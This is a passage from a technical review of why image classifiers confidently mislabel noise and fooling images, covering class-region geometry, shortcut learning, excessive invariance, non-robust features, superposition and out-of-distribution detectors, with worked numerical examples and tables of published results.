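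Even a squared distance of 50 is too large to explain adversarial examples. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the usual limit of 8/255, the squared distance is only 3. The ellipsoid model shows that distance falls as dimension rises, but it doesn't predict that an attack within the usual limit will succeed.

The model also depends heavily on the radii. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1 would be at a squared distance of (√512 − 1)², or 468, from a random image, which is almost as far as another random image. A high-dimensional set is close to everything only if it is also large. Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii so that the ellipsoid's volume would roughly match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's region, which they had also assumed to be an ellipsoid. But an ellipsoid with these radii has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the whole input space.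 The network's region lies inside that space, so the estimate can't be right.

The distances the researchers measured on real networks are better evidence. They recorded how far each search moved from its starting noise before confidence passed 90%. The average squared distance was about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for those with the highest-dimensional ones. For the "truck" class, they also started searches from photographs of other classes, and these moved slightly less far. All these distances are upper limits, because a search may miss the nearest accepted image. For a standard network, almost any image therefore has a close neighbour that the network confidently assigns to whichever class one chooses.

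### How much of the spread is starting noise?

If a search barely moves, its result is still mostly the noise it started from. Uniform noise varies equally in all D = 3,072 dimensions, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. A finite sample of N images gives a slightly lower figure, roughly D / (1 + D/N). A million images of untouched noise would therefore score about 3,063, and the samples from the standard network scored about 3,060. The measurement hardly distinguishes the images the network accepted from the starting noise.

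The same applies to CLIP. At its full resolution, a million images of pure noise would score about 131,000, close to the reported 135,000. This could also explain why the gibberish caption scored the same as the real ones, since every search began with the same kind of noise.

The study's appendices support this reading. For standard networks, the variances of the samples cluster narrowly around 0.1 in every direction, close to the 1/12 (0.083) that uniform noise would give. The samples also have as much fine detail as coarse structure, like white noise, whereas photographs have much more coarse structure than fine detail. The doubt about the starting point remains, because the appendices report how far the searches that began with photographs moved, but not the participation ratio of their results.

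Leftover noise could raise the figures for robust networks too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers, notes that evenly spread noise pulls the participation ratio towards the full number of dimensions. Suppose the samples of a class varied equally in just 10 directions, with some noise in all 3,072. If the noise made up half of the total variance, the participation ratio would be about 40. At 80% it would be about 232, and at 99% about 2,981. A participation ratio of 250 could therefore come from a fairly simple set of images with noise added.

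This also makes the comparison with people less fair than it seems. Salvatore and colleagues measured clean photographs, but people would also recognise many photographs with visible noise. The set of images that people confidently call a cat is therefore larger than the set of cat photographs, and its participation ratio is probably higher than 10. Nobody has measured that ratio by the same procedure, which would require a person to judge every step of a search.

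These results do not show whether the network's region is large or small. If the network accepted a large share of all possible images as cats, random members of that region would look like noise and would also score about 3,060. But the region could instead consist of countless tiny pockets, with one close to every noise image. A million searches from different starting points would then end in pockets scattered as widely as the starting points, which would produce the same score.

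### Near to everything, but not necessarily large

Salvatore and colleagues reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a 3,060-dimensional region should contain exponentially more images than a 10-dimensional one. They write that such a region "fills up nearly all of image space", but this can't be literally true of each class, because two classes can't both have more than 90% of the probability. The ten regions of a CIFAR-10 network therefore don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space, even though all ten had participation ratios near 3,060.

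The true share could be far smaller than a tenth. For example, images whose colour values all lie between 0.05 and 0.95 vary equally in every direction, so their participation ratio is 3,072. But they fill only 0.9 to the power 3,072, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of input space.

A set of inputs can also be very rare and still lie close to nearly every other input. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that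 sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of this dataset. If the classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the lowest fraction p of a bell curve.

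With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. The errors are furthest from other points on average when they form a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, because a random point's height above or below it has a standard deviation of only 0.045. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore starts only 0.10 above the equator, close to nearly every other point.

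This theorem requires only a few errors and a sphere with many dimensions. It does not depend on the dimension of the error region or on any fault in the network's design. Real images may be less constrained. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and was at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry did not force its errors to be that close.

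*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of argument to other data, including images. One result applies to classes whose examples spread fairly evenly through input space. As the number of values per image grows, a randomly chosen image becomes almost certain to be either misclassified already or close enough to another label that a tiny average change to its values would switch it.

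Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real images satisfy this condition. They used photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures, at several resolutions. Each class's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of input values grew, so the images don't satisfy the condition. With their estimates, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

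Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions. For a classifier built on CLIP, the average squared change per value at which 90% of attacks on the seed photographs succeeded was ten times smaller in images 400 pixels wide than in images 64 pixels wide. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total squared change rose about fourfold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the distribution of images or from the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the high-dimensional theorems as a warning about geometry and expresses doubt that they alone explain practical adversarial examples.

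Unlike these accounts, Salvatore and colleagues blame the dimension of the network's own class regions. A different kind of training could reduce that dimension, whereas the number of values in an image is fixed and photographs already have few dimensions.

### Searching on random slices

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of starting noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a CIFAR-10 training image of a class other than the target and let the search move only within a random flat slice of input space. A one-dimensional slice is a line and a two-dimensional slice is a plane. They measured how many dimensions the slice needed for the search to reliably reach 50% confidence in the target class.

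The method estimates a region's effective dimension by finding how many dimensions a random flat slice needs to meet it reliably. In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane almost always meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two random lines almost always miss each other. Similarly, if a random slice of a 3,072-dimensional space needs 60 dimensions to meet a region reliably, the region behaves as though it had 3,012 dimensions.

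In a ResNet with 20 layers, the region for every class had more than 3,000 dimensions, so slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach it. Fort and colleagues report that the choice of starting images made no difference, which is good evidence that the high dimension is not merely an effect of the starting noise.

However, the study's measure of dimension differs from the participation ratio because it depends on how much of the view from the starting image the region takes up, so a small region nearby can count for more than a large one far away. A low-dimensional slice through a photograph will usually meet a region that has parts in many directions, whatever the region's volume. The regions also include inputs outside the permitted range of colour values, where ReLU networks can become confident simply because the input is large. The experiment therefore confirms that accepted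 inputs are easy to reach from almost anywhere, but it doesn't measure what share of valid images a network accepts.

Another difficulty is that published measurements of the photographs themselves disagree. In 2022, Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, whereas Salvatore and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 study, report about 10. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match photographs on this measure. But Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most about 121. The figure of 260 must therefore be an error or use a different definition.

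### Do robust networks need fewer dimensions?

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that the more robust of their 18 networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and that lower-dimensional regions would be further from a random image. The results agreed with both predictions, but they aren't independent if the samples keep their starting noise. It takes a larger change to alter a robust network's output, so a search has to move further to reach 90% confidence and replaces more of the noise, which lowers the participation ratio. The threshold adds to this effect, because a robust network seldom gives 90% confidence even to a real photograph.

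Samples with fewer dimensions also don't necessarily vary in the same directions as photographs. The researchers compared the directions in which the samples and the photographs varied most. For standard networks, the two sets of directions were no closer than chance would predict, and for the most robust networks they were only slightly closer.

Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend for robustness to noise, blur and other image damage. Networks with higher-dimensional regions kept more of their accuracy on damaged test photographs. Wider networks and networks with more training images also had higher-dimensional regions, while networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can't generalise, had lower-dimensional ones. Averaging the predictions of several networks was the only improvement that reduced the dimension. Each added network ruled out roughly the same number of further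 directions, as expected if an image has to satisfy all the networks at once.

These findings are compatible with those of Salvatore and colleagues, because resisting random damage is different from resisting a deliberate attack. But they suggest that reducing the dimension would not improve a network in every respect.

Robustness is also not a reliable sign that a network responds to images as people do. Feather and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks and found no clear relationship between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator instead of raw noise to find pictures on which four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, disagreed. They compared the classifiers' labels with human judgements and concluded that a robust network can still draw the boundaries between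 its classes in different places from people.

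## Does training itself teach networks to ignore what makes an object recognisable?

Training rewards a classifier for telling its listed classes apart. One reliable cue can be enough for that, so training doesn't force the network to use the rest of the object. Experiments with planted cues confirm that networks often rely on such a cue alone. Other experiments found that a picture's content can change completely while the network's logits stay the same, and that photographs contain predictive patterns people don't use. It is less clear how much this explains confident labels for static, because most of the experiments used adversarial examples or altered digits.

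### One cue is enough

Ordinary training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss depends only on p, so it is the same whichever parts of the image produced that probability.

Suppose a network has to tell zebras from lions, and either of two cues would separate them perfectly. The stripes cue is +1 for every zebra and −1 for every lion. The outline cue is +0.1 for every zebra and −0.1 for every lion, smaller because outlines are harder to extract from pixels. The zebra logit minus the lion logit is

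w₁ × stripes + w₂ × outline,

and both weights start at zero. A training step on a zebra raises each weight in proportion to (1 − p) × the value of its cue, and a step on a lion has the same effect. So w₂ is always a tenth of w₁, and the outline contributes a hundredth as much to the lead as the stripes do. When the lead reaches 10, the stripes account for 9.9 of it. By then 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.000045, so the weights have almost stopped changing.

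| Input | Stripes | Outline | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a zebra | +1 | +0.1 | zebra | 99.995% |
| Striped wallpaper | +1 | 0 | zebra | 99.995% |
| Lion painted with stripes | +1 | −0.1 | zebra | 99.994% |
| Blank grey sheet | −1 | 0 | lion | 99.995% |

The network labels the grey sheet "lion" because every training image without stripes was a lion. It classifies all its photographs correctly but has learned almost nothing about what a lion looks like.

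Deep networks can neglect the slower cue even more completely. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only their horizontal position. Longer training, a different design and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that a class's most frequent features slow the learning of its rarer ones.

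*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data, in which the cues are easy to identify. A simple cue and several complex ones each predicted the class perfectly. Scrambling the complex cues did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, but scrambling the simple cue reduced them to guessing. The result held for several network designs, including on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

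Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that revealed the digit's class. A ResNet made no training errors, but it got 73.8% of the test digits wrong when they lacked the extra pixel. In another version, each class had its own background texture during training, and the test digits had random backgrounds. The error rate was then 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing, although the digits were still there.

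*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. It notes related findings in animal psychology and education, so the problem may not be limited to machines. Shortcuts explain fooling images well when the images contain a visible hint of the class, such as the red stitching labelled "baseball". They explain static less well, because nobody has identified the cue in it. Photographs also rarely offer a cue as perfect as a planted pixel, and the best networks in the visual anagram test did use the arrangement of parts.

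### Replacing the picture without changing the logits

What an ordinary network has ignored is hard to determine because its layers discard information. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built classifiers that discard nothing before the final choice of label. In the simplest version, each step splits its numbers into two halves, a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with b + f(a), where f is a small network. If a = 3, b = 5 and f(3) = 4, the output is 3 and 9. Since the output still contains the 3, one can calculate f(3) again and subtract it from 9 to recover the 5. A network made of such steps can run backwards from its output to the exact image.

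The output therefore has as many numbers as the image. A few of them serve as the logits, one for each class, and the classifier does not use the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had the same logits as the first, so the network gave every class the same probability as it had for the first image. This worked for digits and for ImageNet, where the network's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of an 18-layer ResNet. A gradient search produced approximately the same effect on an ordinary 152-layer ResNet.

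A classifier can give many images the same logits without being faulty, but here the ignored numbers also determined which object the picture showed. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the ignored numbers of their digit network, its test error was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits.

They explain why cross-entropy permits this in terms of information. If ten digits are equally common, knowing the label is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The information that an image x gives about its label y divides into two parts:

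I(y; x) = I(y; logits) + I(y; ignored numbers | logits).

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers add once the logits are known. Training increases the first term, which can't rise above 3.3 bits because the label is then certain. The ignored numbers may still contain all the same information, based on quite different properties of the image. If someone changes those properties and leaves the shortcut alone, the logits don't change.

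The proposed remedy adds a second classifier, which tries to read the label from the ignored numbers. The new loss for one example is

−ln p(correct class, from the logits) + ln q(correct class, from the ignored numbers).

The main network learns to lower this loss while the second classifier learns to raise it. If the second classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99%, its term is −0.01. If it can only guess among ten classes, the term is −2.3, so the main network can lower the loss by removing class information from the ignored numbers. An invertible network can't discard that information, so it has to move it into the logits. The researchers also added a term that encourages the two sets of numbers to be independent. They proved that if the ignored numbers end up with no information about the class, the logits keep all the class information that survives a change in the data.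 The proof assumes that the change doesn't give the ignored numbers any new information about the class, alone or in combination with the logits.

In tests on digits, replacing the ignored numbers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. In the same invertible network, the error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% without the planted pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. Both error rates are still very high for MNIST. The ignored numbers also kept a good deal of class information, since a classifier trained on them was right about 72% of the time.

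Most pictures in the demonstration show a recognisable object with the wrong label, which is evidence of invariance, but they don't look like static. The new loss doesn't train the network to reject static, because it only moves information about the listed classes from one part of the output to another.

### Resisting small changes can make it worse

Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its label when someone changes an image slightly. If a change within the permitted size alters what people see, the network learns to ignore that change too. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey. No network can keep the right label under all such changes, because it would have to give the grey image ten different labels.

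Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this already happens within the limits researchers use for MNIST. For each test digit, they looked for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it. Some versions changed only a few pixels (26 on average when the attack succeeded), and others could change any pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

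The few-pixel attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, the attack with a limit of 0.3 on 21, and the attack with a limit of 0.4 on 37. A researcher who edited digits by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded on 88% of 50 images. The next table shows how often each network agreed with people's new label for the successfully altered digits.

| Network | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
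|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a different defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust network did worse than the ordinary one, although the middle column is based on few images. In further tests, training against larger changes made networks agree with people less. Jacobsen (2019) had earlier reported the same kind of harm in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

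A mathematical guarantee doesn't stop a network from ignoring what makes a digit recognisable. One network was proven to give the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any pixel changes within the 0.4 limit. The proof is correct, but it also covers changes that turn one digit into another, which make the original label wrong. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing.

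Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a network can still do well on ordinary digits because MNIST's digits are neat and centred, which lets crude properties predict the class. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness indicates an 8 fairly well in MNIST and hardly changes when the image is altered slightly, but it has little to do with what makes something an 8. When the researchers also shifted and rotated the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

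These results are compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, because the two tests concern different inputs. Tramèr and colleagues altered a digit within a fixed limit and checked only the label, whereas a metamer can be any distance from the original photograph but must produce matching activations inside the network. Adversarial training can remove some distant inputs that the network treats as matching a photograph and still make it too insensitive to changes close to each training image.

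### Mislabelled images that teach the right classes

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) examines the features networks use, rather than those they ignore through excessive invariance. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means that it predicts the class. It is also *robust* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose a faint pattern measures +0.02 in cats (y = +1) and −0.02 in dogs (y = −1). The pattern predicts the class perfectly in unaltered photographs, but an attacker who can shift its value by 0.03 can reverse its sign every time, so it is useful but non-robust.

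To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network labels the photograph "cat".
3. Store the image, which people still see as a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it from scratch, and test that network on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

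| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the old one (every dog becomes a cat, for example) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row reports the strictest test, because a network that learned from what people can see would call dogs cats and get every ordinary dog wrong. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. It could do this only by learning something from the tiny changes that also holds for real cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable partly because they use patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice.

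This suggests that the labels given to some fooling inputs may have some basis. Static labelled "cat", for example, might contain strong versions of patterns that are faintly present in real cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, suggests that people may miss such patterns because human eyesight isn't sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. But Ilyas and colleagues tested images that still showed an ordinary object, and a pattern that predicts the class of a photograph is not evidence that static containing it shows a cat.

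### Objections and replies

Preetum Nakkiran objected to Ilyas and colleagues' account by constructing adversarial examples that don't fool other networks. A network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs, so some adversarial examples exploit only faults in one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and reply that useful but fragile patterns are enough to keep networks vulnerable even if there are other causes.

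Gabriel Goh pointed out that the small changes might also add faint visible features of the new class. Goh found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the result with fixed labels, where visible features mostly match the wrong class. Goh also noted that a robust, useful feature mixed with useless noise would count as a useful, non-robust feature under the definition. The reply is that a network trained on such mixtures would not have succeeded on ordinary photographs.

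In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They made images that kept only the features used by an ordinary network, or only those used by an adversarially trained one, and trained new networks on them in several ways. The table gives the resulting accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs, as a share of the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original photographs.

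| Training method | Features of the robust network | Features of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive (matching two versions of the same image) | 78% | 7% |
| Diffusion (removing noise) | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues call the ordinary network's features shortcuts tied to one way of training. That seems fair if it means the features aren't widely useful, but it doesn't show that they fail to predict the class, since Ilyas and colleagues' networks correctly labelled untouched photographs. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern whose only use is to separate cats from dogs.

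Li and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns Ilyas and colleagues' report that ordinary training on images containing only robust features gives a robust network. Li and colleagues found that little of this robustness remained under a stronger attack, and one such network was only about 12% accurate. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and part of the problem must come from the network or its training.

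*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of error. A network learns to keep its label under the random transformations used in training, so if an attack adds a genuine pattern, the false label should survive them too. Under a standard kind of attack, it did about 95% of the time. In a contrasting set of attacked images, the transformations restored the correct label about 86% of the time, which suggests that those attacks mostly worked in some other way. The study notes that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

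### When features share the same neurons

Another explanation involves *superposition*, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A layer with 512 neurons has a 512-dimensional activation space, in which at most 512 directions can all be at right angles to each other. A ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using a layer of this size.

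Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

aⱼ + the sum over other features i of aᵢ × (overlap of i and j),

where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is really present. Suppose ten other features each overlap with "lion" by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain two of them at strength 1, which adds a false lion reading of 0.2, small enough for the network to disregard. An input that contains all ten at once gives a reading of 1.0, the same as a real lion. Training seldom penalises this because such combinations don't occur in photographs.

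That is a plausible mechanism for fooling inputs, but the experiments on superposition have tested adversarial examples instead. Stevinson and colleagues first used an artificial task in which they could control the number of dimensions and calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. With fewer dimensions than classes, the changes found by a gradient search closely matched those their theory predicted. The directions no longer overlapped when there were as many dimensions as classes, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in this task.

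They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the features through a narrow final layer. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected the other classes' logits, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between the final class directions can't be the main reason they succeeded in the ten-dimensional case, although overlap in earlier layers might be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that these tests measured correlations with the final layer and did not identify the features inside the network.

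Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They used toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in a real ResNet-18, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations using a few features at a time. Its descriptions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks working by activating many overlapping features.

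The evidence from the real network is indirect. An adversarially trained network might be easier to describe only because it responds to less fine detail, regardless of how it stores its features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition in a real network to test whether its vulnerability changed.

They also reinterpret the mislabelled-image experiment. In their view, the small changes activate combinations of useful features that overlap with the target class, so a new network can learn about the class from these changes. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes a link between them. Adversarial training may make a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space. In toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly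 the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack of a given size would always overwhelm the weak ones first. Elimadi also tested only a range of settings chosen because adversarial training consistently removed more features there.

### Which errors should networks share?

These explanations have different implications for whether an input that fools one network will fool another. Ilyas and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues stated their predictions explicitly, while the predictions for shortcuts and excessive invariance are inferences from those explanations.

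| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Networks trained on the same data accept the same cue | Evolved patterns often kept their label on a second copy of a network, less often on a different design |
| Excessive invariance | All networks have the fault, but may ignore different things | Late metamers of ordinary networks seldom kept their label on other networks |
| Predictive but fragile patterns | Attacks transfer between networks that learn the same patterns | Attacks transferred well between designs but poorly between training methods |
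| Superposition | Attacks transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same way | Transfer varied with the overlaps in artificial tasks |

Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction on five network designs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled images. We would expect this if both effects depend on shared patterns, though five designs are a small sample. Li and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since networks trained for different purposes are less likely to learn the same patterns.

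In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, 98% of attacks transferred when the structure of the data forced every network to arrange its features in the same way, but only 5% did when the features were unrelated and each network arranged them differently. The theory therefore fits almost any rate of transfer unless someone measures the overlaps first. In their CIFAR-10 transformers, the overlaps between classes were similar across training runs, which would favour transfer, but the researchers measured transfer only in the artificial task.

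None of the four accounts fits every kind of fooling input. Shared shortcuts or patterns can explain why two networks often gave an evolved image the same label, but not why the two were rarely both nearly certain of it. They explain late metamers even less well, since these mostly fool only the network used to make them. Excessive invariance that differs between networks fits metamers better, and superposition could produce such differences if networks arrange their features differently.

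## Can a detector tell that the input is not an example of the class?

One could leave the classifier as it is and add a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs, an approach called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence fail on images optimised for confidence. Detectors that use the classifier's internal features can do much better, depending on the network, but they also reject images that people recognise easily. Models that estimate how likely an input is to occur can rate a blank image as more likely than a photograph. The standard benchmarks reveal little of these problems because they consist mostly of real photographs.

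### Three scores and a threshold

Most detectors calculate a score from the outputs or features of a classifier that has finished training. The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is just the confidence:

s(x) = the largest p(c | x) over all classes c.

A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score is still highly competitive with more elaborate ones.

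The *energy score* uses all the logits. *SABRE* (2026) describes it as the logarithm of their summed exponentials:

ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Unlike confidence, this score depends on the logits' overall level, so it can flag an input whose logits are all low. But ordinary training does not control that level, so unfamiliar inputs may not have low logits.

The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features from which the network calculates its logits. Someone first runs the training images through the network and works out the average features μ_c of each class. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For an input with features g, the score is

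the smallest value, over all classes c, of (g − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ_c).

If the features vary independently, this is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by that feature's variance. A small difference therefore adds a lot to the sum if the feature hardly varies among the training images.

Suppose a network has two features, g₁ and g₂, and its logits are g₁ for "cat" and −g₁ for "dog". Cat photographs average (5, 0) and dog photographs average (−5, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for g₁ and 0.1 for g₂.

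| Input | Features | Logits (cat, dog) | Confidence | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat photograph | 5, 0 | 5, −5 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Faint cat-like pattern | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | 98.2% | 2.0 | 9 |
| Odd image | 5, 1 | 5, −5 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 100 |

The faint pattern has a much lower energy score than the cat photograph, although the classifier still labels it with 98.2% confidence. The logits don't depend on g₂, so the odd image has the same logits as the photograph, and only its Mahalanobis score is unusual.

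Turning a score into a detector requires a threshold, which is often set to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 1,000 familiar photographs, the 50 with the most suspicious scores are then flagged. A detector that flagged inputs at random at that rate would catch 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Even a detector that caught all of them could raise many more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs were fooling inputs, it would flag about 500 ordinary photographs along with those 10.

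A detector's threshold must be set on photographs that were not used to fit the detector. One detector in Borji's 2026 study had its threshold set on the same images used to fit it. It flagged every altered image, but it also wrongly flagged 77% of held-out photographs.

### Photographs changed beyond recognition

Borji reversed both conditions of an ordinary adversarial example, so that the change had to be large and the label had to stay the same:

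distance(x, x′) > ε and label(x′) = y.

Here x is the original photograph, y is its class, x′ is the altered image, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values. Borji proposed this kind of image in 2022. Nie and colleagues independently reached nearly the same definition in 2025 and applied it to ImageNet networks. According to Borji, their searches kept the label in 80% to 99% of cases, but other networks gave that label to fewer than 5% of the resulting images.

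Borji's search adjusts the pixels over 60 steps to keep confidence in the original class high. If the image gets closer to the photograph than ε, the search pushes it back out to that distance. At a distance of 16, the typical colour value has changed by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 allows a distance of at most 1.7.

Borji made the CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. A separately trained VGG-11 and five people then classified them. The people could answer with one of the ten classes or "cannot tell".

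| Distance from the photograph | ResNet-18 correct | VGG-11 correct | People correct | People choosing "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 8% | 83% |

The ResNet-18's perfect accuracy is partly due to selection, because Borji kept only images whose label remained the same after the search. Nearly every search succeeded, so this excluded very few images.

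The figures for people are rough. Only 12 of the five participants' 260 judgements were at the largest distance, and of those, one was correct and ten were "cannot tell". At a distance of 12, about two of 23 were correct. The true rate at these distances could well be 2% or 20%, but it is clearly far below the network's. Most of these images also meet the stricter test for a fooling input, because people could reject every label and usually did.

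Borji used VGG-11 as a stand-in for people, but the table shows it is a poor one. It recognised almost half of the images that people could hardly recognise, so it probably uses some of the same cues as the ResNet-18. A comparison with random noise supports this. When Borji instead added noise of the same size to the photographs, VGG-11's accuracy at a distance of 16 fell to 14.5%. People scored 5% with the noise and 8% with the altered images, but there were too few judgements to tell whether that difference is real.

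By a distance of 5, the texture statistics of the altered images no longer resembled those of the photographs, but traces of the edges remained even at 16. A vision transformer handled these images worse than a second convolutional network did. At every distance from 2.5 upwards, the share of its normal accuracy that it kept was 8 to 11 percentage points lower. Borji had expected the transformer to recognise the remaining outlines better, because vision transformers are thought to rely more on shape than convolutional networks do.

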